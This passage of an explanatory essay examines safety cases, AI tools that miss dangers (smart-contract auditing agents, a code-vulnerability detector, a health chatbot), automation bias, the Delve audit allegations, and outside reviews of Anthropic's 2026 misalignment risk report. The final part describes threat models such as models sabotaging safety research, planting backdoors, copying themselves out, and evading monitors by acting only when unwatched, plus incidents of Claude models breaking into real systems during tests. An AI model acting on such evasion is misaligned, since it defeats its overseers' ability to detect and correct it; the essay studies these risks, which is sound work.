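Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who must argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, who called safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". Leveson also worries that a regulator who reads such an argument will adopt its authors' outlook instead of challenging it.

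The Nimrod example supports her argument. If a team would write a favourable case as readily for a dangerous aircraft as for a safe one, a reader learns nothing about the aircraft from the case's existence. Diagrams can make such a case more persuasive. Many safety cases use goal structuring notation, a chart that starts with the claim that the system is safe and branches down to the evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen charts yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

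Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, doubts that the bias is so serious. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from it badly too. In another, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, he said he knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias among assessors who worked with safety cases. This is one expert's experience, and it is also consistent with a bias that both systems share. Ladkin accepts that rules can encourage bias, and gives the example of a standard that lets developers justify using software for a new purpose by citing its record in an old one, which he considers weak evidence. This resembles the reasoning that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

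Supporters of safety cases can reply that a good one requires its writers to state what would make each claim false and then look for evidence of it. For example, the claim that the duct was hot only during engine start is false if crews use it in flight, and asking one pilot would have settled the question. Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist at the University of York, argues that the method needs people who can challenge a case as well as people who can write one, and that the challengers are too often missing. He and his colleague John McDermid also want writers to argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and to say where more work is needed.

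Searching for objections answers Leveson's criticism only if someone wants to find them. Safety case authors who already believe their conclusion may think of weak objections and dismiss them. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. The search therefore needs a separate critic with access to the system and a reason to find faults. Giving someone that role is not enough, since QinetiQ was supposed to fill it for the Nimrod.

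### Risk cases and the new regulator

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to show that their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The name matters because readers are more likely to question a case with no open hazards if it is called a risk case. He proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write the cases instead of paying contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted each case to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. It should give "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a British legal standard that is met when further precautions would cost far too much for the safety they add.

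Many of these criticisms had been made before. Lord Cullen heard similar ones at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what was happening on the ground.

In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how it managed airworthiness, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. Named officers called duty holders are now personally responsible for risks to life, and one of them owns the whole safety case for each aircraft type in service, which makes it harder to pass responsibility around.

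The name "risk case" did not last, and the regulator still uses "safety case", with almost the same definition that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. Some of the old problems also persisted. The regulator's own audits found that people understood safety cases poorly, and that many contained evidence but no argument connecting it to a claim. The regulator commissioned a study, which reported in 2016, and rewrote its guidance.

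### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Nobody has good evidence on how much safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers who consider some criticisms of the method credible, point out that the same is true of most safety activities. The method has spread anyway. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend it for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. AI developers' risk reports also make arguments like those in safety cases.

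Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose a fleet without a safety case has a 5 percent chance of a fatal accident each year, and a safety case halves it. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 940 years of fleet operation in each group. With 20 fleets in each group, that would take 47 years. Comparing industries before and after they adopted safety cases is quicker but less reliable, because a disaster such as Piper Alpha usually brings new equipment, training and inspections along with safety cases.

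Researchers could run a quicker, narrower test by inserting known errors into safety cases, such as a reference to a fire suppression system that does not exist, and counting how many the reviewers find. This would measure the reviewers' miss rate, but not whether operators fix the hazards that reviewers report.

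## AI systems that report no threat

Researchers can show an AI system hundreds of known flaws and count how many it reports, so its miss rate is much easier to measure than that of a safety reviewer or an intelligence service. In several tests from 2026, leading systems missed between a third and just over half of the dangers that experts had identified. Such misses do more harm when people stop looking for themselves, and experiments with simulated flights and medical scans have tested whether they do.

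### Missed flaws in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. A thief who exploits a flaw in one can take the money immediately, and the loss is usually permanent, so developers pay auditors to examine the code before release. In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMBench, a test of whether AI agents can do this work. It uses 120 flaws that human auditors had found in 40 codebases.

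The best agent in the original EVMBench test found 45.6 percent of the known flaws. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test between 28 February and 8 March with 26 combinations of models, settings and scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands). The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found 57 of the 120 flaws, or 47.5 percent, but found none of the known flaws in ten of the 40 codebases. The weakest agent found 16.7 percent.

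Auditors had published most of these flaws before the models came out, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real thefts that happened after mid-February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade, a miss rate of 35 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 percent. That range includes 37.5 percent, the miss rate at which relying on an assessor stopped being worthwhile in the earlier worked example.

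In most of these misses, the agent only listed the problems it found, and a reader would have to infer that the rest of the code was sound. On a project called Sequence, though, Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly marked a component as secure even though it contained one of the known flaws. None of the 26 agents found either of the two flaws in that project.

A developer could not have avoided the problem by picking the top-scoring agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools came second on the old flaws but last of eight on the recent thefts. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to five percentage points, and giving a model more time to reason sometimes lowered it. Most agents were tested only once, so some of these differences are noise, but a buyer relying on a single ranking would have the same problem.

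Neither version of the test penalised false alarms, so an agent could improve its score by reporting everything that looked suspicious. An agent tuned to raise fewer false alarms would probably miss more threats.

These scores are for models released by 19 February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones, which probably miss fewer flaws, though people are also likely to trust them more. Peng and colleagues recommend running an agent before release, because most agents reliably catch familiar mistakes such as missing access controls. But they warn that developers who rely on it alone risk "a false sense of security".

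### Why a detector passed vulnerable code

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, April 2026) looks more closely at why an AI system passes bad code. It describes Phoenix, a detector of unsafe code in C and C++ programs that runs three small open models in turn. The first model cuts a function down to the lines that matter. The second writes a specification of what safe code must do there, such as checking an input's length before copying it. The third judges whether the code meets the specification.

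The best version missed 60 of about 430 vulnerable functions, or 14 percent. In 44 of those, the judge confidently concluded that the vulnerable code met the specification. About 25 of the misses happened because the specification was incomplete, so code could satisfy every line of it and still be dangerous. In about 15, the judge found a boundary check but missed that it was useless. For example, one function in PHP's source code kept looping as long as an unsigned number was at least zero, which is always true because unsigned numbers cannot be negative. In about 15 more, the judge passed code that met only part of the specification. The remaining few depended on the design of the wider program.

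A reviewer who accepted the Nimrod safety case's entry for a non-existent fire suppression system would have made the same mistake the judge made with the loop.

The 14 percent figure makes Phoenix look better at assessing unfamiliar code than it is. The second model wrote each specification by comparing the vulnerable function with the developers' later fix, so the specification indicated what kind of flaw to look for. Without it, the same judge missed 56 percent. Larger models would probably be better at spotting a useless check, but an incomplete specification would still mislead them if they relied on it alone.

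### Why thousands of findings do not show how many flaws remain

Both tests count only known flaws. Phoenix also flagged 97 functions that developers had patched and the benchmark labelled as safe. Wang and Huang examined these supposed false alarms and found that 17 pointed to genuine security concerns.

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in software that is in use. A company can count the real flaws its AI has found, but it cannot work out the miss rate from that count. A scanner that has found 5,000 real flaws has missed half of the total if the software contained 10,000, and 95 percent if it contained 100,000.

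Engineers can try to estimate the total by running two scanners and comparing the results, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one scanner finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*ab* / *c*.

The reasoning is that if the second scanner found half of the first one's flaws, it probably found half of all the flaws. This works only if all flaws are about equally hard to find. In the 22 recent thefts that Peng and colleagues studied, some flaws were much harder to find than others. All or nearly all of the eight agents found the flaw in six cases, only one found it in another five, and none found it in four.

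Suppose a program contains 500 easy flaws and 500 hard ones, and each scanner has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. Each scanner finds about 500 flaws, including about 410 that both find. The formula gives a total of about 610. The scanners have found about 590 between them, so engineers would conclude that about 20 flaws remain. In fact about 410 remain, and nearly all of them are hard ones. AI checkers that share blind spots would make the estimate too low in the same way.

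Fixing thousands of flaws makes software safer, but people may read a long list of repairs as evidence that few flaws remain. Testing an AI system on deliberately planted flaws would give a better estimate of the share it misses.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital may also get a false all-clear. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 clinician-written scenarios, each in 16 variations. The study compared the chatbot's advice with the clinicians' judgment of how urgently the patient needed care.

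ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52 percent of the emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. The smart-contract agents also caught familiar dangers but missed less obvious ones.

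Some versions of the scenarios included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this changed the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. This is worrying because frightened people often look for reassurance, and the patient supplies most of the chatbot's evidence.

Advice to see a doctor tomorrow is not a complete all-clear, and the test used written scenarios from early 2026, not patients. The test also cannot show how many people would have sought emergency care without the chatbot. The advice could harm those people most.

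### Judging research and answering consistently

Developers also want AI systems to assess research, including AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between paired safety research proposals, using 92 pairs. In August 2026 the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Guessing would score 50 percent on average, and with 92 pairs luck could easily move the score ten points either way, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

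Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. TASTE compares proposals, so it does not measure how often a model misses a danger. But if a model cannot tell which of two proposals experts prefer, its approval of a proposal offers little assurance.

Even a high average score on a single test can understate how often a model fails. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. In November 2026 the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

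Small random errors could produce a drop of that size. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, has an 86 percent chance of being right five times in a row (0.97 to the fifth power). Repeating a check can reveal random errors but not systematic ones, because a model that always fails on one variant of a question will fail however often someone asks it. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with these much less than with text. This is a reason for caution about using general models to watch cameras or read scans.

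### What people do when an automated aid stays silent

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow incorrect advice.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for both with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. The students had to keep a marker on target while watching gauges for events that needed a response. Half of them also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers told these students that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

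When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges were in plain view. Students without a computer responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews did no better than individuals.

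These were students in a laboratory, but radiologists have made similar errors. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide which patients needed a follow-up scan. The first time, the radiologists had no AI results. The other three times, the researchers gave them invented results, attributed to an AI, that labelled four abnormal X-rays as normal. The table gives the radiologists' miss rates for these four X-rays.

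| What the radiologists had | Miss rate when the AI result was a false all-clear |
|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% |
| AI result that would stay on file | 33.0% |
| AI result that would not stay on file | 26.7% |
| AI result that would stay on file, with suspicious areas outlined | 20.7% |

The false all-clear made the radiologists miss far more, although outlining the suspicious areas reduced the effect. The sample was only six radiologists and four X-rays, so the individual percentages are rough.

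Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded about 20 percent correctly and very experienced ones 46 percent. The wrong suggestions included both false alarms and false reassurance.

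There is weaker evidence of a similar change among programmers. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. None mentioned security in their first instructions to the assistant, including some who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. They had come to treat security as something to check afterwards, when it competes with deadlines. The study had no comparison group and concerned an assistant that writes code, so it cannot show how engineers respond when an AI detector reports no flaws.

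### When AI support improves detection

The best evidence in favour of AI support comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones.

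Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the ordinary group, while radiologists' reading work was 44 percent lower with AI. The extra cancers could have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so a later report by Gommers and colleagues (2026) compared interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the ordinary group had 1.76. This result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure.

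When the AI gave a mammogram a low-risk score, the clinics dropped the precaution of a second reading, but a radiologist still looked at every image. MASAI did not test letting the software dismiss low-risk mammograms by itself, which would mean relying on it much more heavily.

A simple calculation helps explain why an aid can do harm in a flight simulator and good in a screening clinic. Let *h* be the miss rate of people working alone, *m* the miss rate of the AI, and *s* the miss rate of people when the AI has wrongly stayed silent. If people catch everything the AI flags, the combined miss rate is *ms*, and the aid reduces misses when

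*m* < *h* / *s*.

In the flight simulation, *h* was 3 percent and *s* was 41 percent, so an aid would have to miss fewer than about 7 percent of events to reduce misses. The aid had little to add because the students were already so good at the task. Reading mammograms is harder. Ordinary screening missed about 26 percent of cancers by Gommers and colleagues' measure. Even if radiologists overlooked 60 percent of the cancers that the AI missed, the AI would reduce misses as long as it missed fewer than about 44 percent of cancers.

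This leaves out false alarms and the time people spend on them. It also treats *s* as fixed, although *s* can rise as people get used to an aid that is nearly always right. It still suggests that the four X-rays in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment were a severe test, because the radiologists found almost all of those abnormalities without help. The experiment shows how strongly a false all-clear can mislead an expert, but it cannot show whether AI makes radiologists worse overall.

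### The accusations against Delve

People can also rely on an all-clear because they believe AI produced it. Delve, an American company, promised to use AI agents to get other companies through security audits in days instead of months. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded it in 2023, and investors soon valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

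Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether a company protects data as it claims. Large companies often require one before buying software. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the protections worked over several months. The company describes its own systems, but the accountant has to design the tests and reach the conclusions.

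In late December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's customers that a public spreadsheet had exposed their confidential reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. The following March, an employee of a former customer, working with people from other customers, published a pseudonymous analysis of the leaked files, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about endpoint security. All 259 Type II reports had the same tests and conclusions, and were missing the same word. Some reports contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of the company.

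The conclusions were also improbable. Every Type II report stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled changes among key staff, because no significant changes had occurred. If each company independently had only a 5 percent chance of such a change during the audit period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about one in 590,000.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues audit reports. It says that Delve organises the evidence and provides a draft, and that licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. It attributes the similar wording to common standards and to templates the auditors supply. It describes the ready-made board minutes and other documents on Delve's platform as starting points for customers to edit. Delve separately denied that it fakes evidence or signs audit reports.

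Shared templates can easily explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words, but they are a poor explanation for identical findings about what happened at each company. However, Kaushik told customers that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports, and a draft cannot show what an auditor later checked or changed. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the drafts without real checks. The firms' records of their tests would be much better evidence of whether this happened than the wording of the drafts.

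If the allegations are true, Delve used AI mostly as a selling point. DeepDelver describes a platform of ready-made forms with very little AI, and says the names of Delve's well-known customers helped overcome doubts about how easy the process was. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik objects that the platform ran more than 600 automated tests, and that DeepDelver admits the platform's AI answered about 70 percent of a security questionnaire.

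DeepDelver says the AI took those answers from policies that the company had adopted but not carried out, so it told a potential buyer about penetration tests and backup drills that had never happened. Like Wirecard's auditors, the AI relied on a corrupt source of evidence. DeepDelver also admits that the company knew its policies were inaccurate and kept quiet. Some buyers ticked a box without reading the SOC 2 report. Others asked for proof that the company could not provide, and it lost several deals.

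Kaushik later apologised to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. The company offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and halted all automation that interacted with audits. He still rejected the accusations and blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the service under false pretences. By April 2026 Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, had dropped the company from its directory. Delve's changes suggest it saw weaknesses in its audit process, but they are not an admission of fraud. How someone obtained the files does not affect whether the reports were accurate.

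The pressures on this market go beyond one company. The Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from the American accountants' professional body for those who review other firms' SOC 2 work. The guidance comes as firms take on more of these audits.

### The breach at LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, shortly after DeepDelver's article appeared, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to AI services. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to LiteLLM's website, the company had SOC 2 Type II certification, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch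 report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work.

The breach does not show that the certificate caused the harm. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used to check its own software. An honest auditor might well have approved of the scanner's use, and might not have discovered that attackers had compromised it. Blaming the certificate would require evidence that a proper audit would have prevented the breach, or that LiteLLM or its users had dropped a precaution because of the certificate. Many people who downloaded the free program had probably never looked at its SOC 2 report.

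LiteLLM nevertheless decided to get certified again. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would use Vanta, a different compliance firm, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later confirmed that an independent auditor had validated the new certification.

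## Outside reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a 186-page assessment of whether those models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as low. Roughly, a model is misaligned if it does things that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has since reviewed two sections of the assessment. Nobody has shown that the rating was wrong, so unlike the Enron and Nimrod cases, this one is still unresolved.

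### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, "Model 2", that it uses only internally. The misalignment section considers the risk that an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes serious harm more likely later. This excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The section lists eight ways a model might do this, including by sabotaging safety research, hiding back doors in code or copying itself to outside computers.

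The argument divides misalignment into three kinds and treats the risk from each as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about its likelihood or harm | Anthropic's claim about prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Prevention is likely |
| Unknown, appearing in many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Prevention is somewhat likely |
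| Unknown, appearing only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Prevention is likely |

Anthropic adds that its eight pathways cover enough of the danger, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Much of this depends on the further claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Without these capabilities, a misaligned model would leave signs in its recorded reasoning and actions, so finding few signs is good evidence that little is wrong. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Israel's leaders relied on a similar assumption in 1973, when the silence of their listening devices reassured them.

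The case for prevention also depends on the assumption that a misaligned model would have to try more than once. If monitoring has an independent 20 percent chance of catching each attempt, a model will probably go undetected if it tries once, but has only about a 1 percent chance of going undetected through twenty attempts (0.8 to the twentieth power). But if the model can tell when monitors are running and acts only when they are not, twenty attempts are no more likely to expose it than one.

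Anthropic lists four limitations. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. They may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Misalignment confined to particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This list is much franker than the Nimrod safety case, but any document that argues for a low rating carries the same risk of confirmation bias.

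In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing its conclusion. He also rejects the claim that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic planned its defences around those eight, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would cope with a danger it had not thought of.

### What Anthropic's own checks missed

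Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "very low" in February and raised it to "low" in August because of incidents in which AI models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

In some of these incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the gap in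 August while gathering material for METR's outside review, before METR had read any of it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search.

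In a separate failure, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so nobody received an alert. Anthropic later ran another model over everything the contractors had typed, and its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read.

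The February assessment had not considered these platforms. Anthropic now says that the risk its models posed in February was low, not very low. The evidence did not support the original rating, even if no harm followed. Anthropic concludes that other unknown problems of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic also asked Claude to review a draft of the misalignment section. A copy of Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

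Claude disclosed its conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful. But it found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may pass it without behaving well elsewhere. Claude also judged one incident to be among the most informative about alignment, and objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of it when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not take the extra time to address them fully.

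Mythos 5's approval is much weaker evidence than its criticisms. If the model could deceive its overseers, it could also write a reassuring review, so its approval cannot support the claim that it lacks this ability. But Anthropic's staff can check its criticism that the data mechanism failed, whatever its motives.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

METR had already reviewed the part of the February assessment about the danger that AI might automate research. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found the assessment's evidence inadequate. The survey of Anthropic's staff was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the assessment's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

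Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR on 20 October, reached a similarly split verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read only Anthropic's internal version of the August document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

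The reviewers called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind the risk rating would detect a higher risk. A low rating from such methods is weak evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

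METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, whatever their tendencies. That reason will weaken as models improve, because a stronger model may not be safe. The rating described the models as of 15 July, and METR's review appeared three months later.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. Since the published review is so critical, Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to silence METR here. A veto can still mislead readers over a series of reviews. If a reviewer writes ten reviews, three of them damning, and the developer blocks two of those three, the public sees one damning review out of eight.

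### The November reviews and the redactions

METR had far more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves.

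This work was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not whether its models were misaligned. The lightweight October review is therefore still the only review supporting the misalignment rating.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but admitted that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly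 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been true, but it left out the most important uncertainty. A reader told "not yet" would assume that the answer was not close to changing.

In the other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One combined measure of test scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

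Outsiders mostly cannot see what persuaded METR to settle on two from such a wide range. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

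Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anyone worried about the pace of AI development has a reason to withhold information that would speed it up. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and readers cannot tell which redactions serve which purpose. A second evaluator could check METR's work without helping competitors if Anthropic showed it the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms.

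### Whether METR is independent

AP (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group". Two months earlier, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had argued that METR is not independent or large enough to check Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, though a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

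METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges cites these ties and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied, since an auditor who had lived with or dated people at the client would have a conflict of interest.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators that information and let them publish reasoned conclusions. It asks that evaluators be expert and independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture,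 so METR need not remain the only assessor.

The November reviews provide some evidence on each of Gyges's objections. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. This supports Gyges's point about authority, because a supervisor with legal powers could have insisted on the check.

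The evidence on independence is more mixed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used the company's models for free for the work. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The team also announced that the models might already have crossed a warning threshold and complained in public about redactions, which a team that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do.

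METR still depends on Anthropic for access. It acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator cannot do this work without access, so controlling access can give a developer some of the power that factories in Gujarat had over their auditors by paying their fees. The greater danger is probably that METR would choose a gentler question or accept a narrower scope, rather than state something false.

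### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, would rely less on the assessor's character. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Auditors need precise claims and settled methods, and neither exists for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims are too vague to verify, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on the test. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

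She gives three reasons. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they rarely learn about privately because sharing with competitors is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from faster progress. Publication would let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

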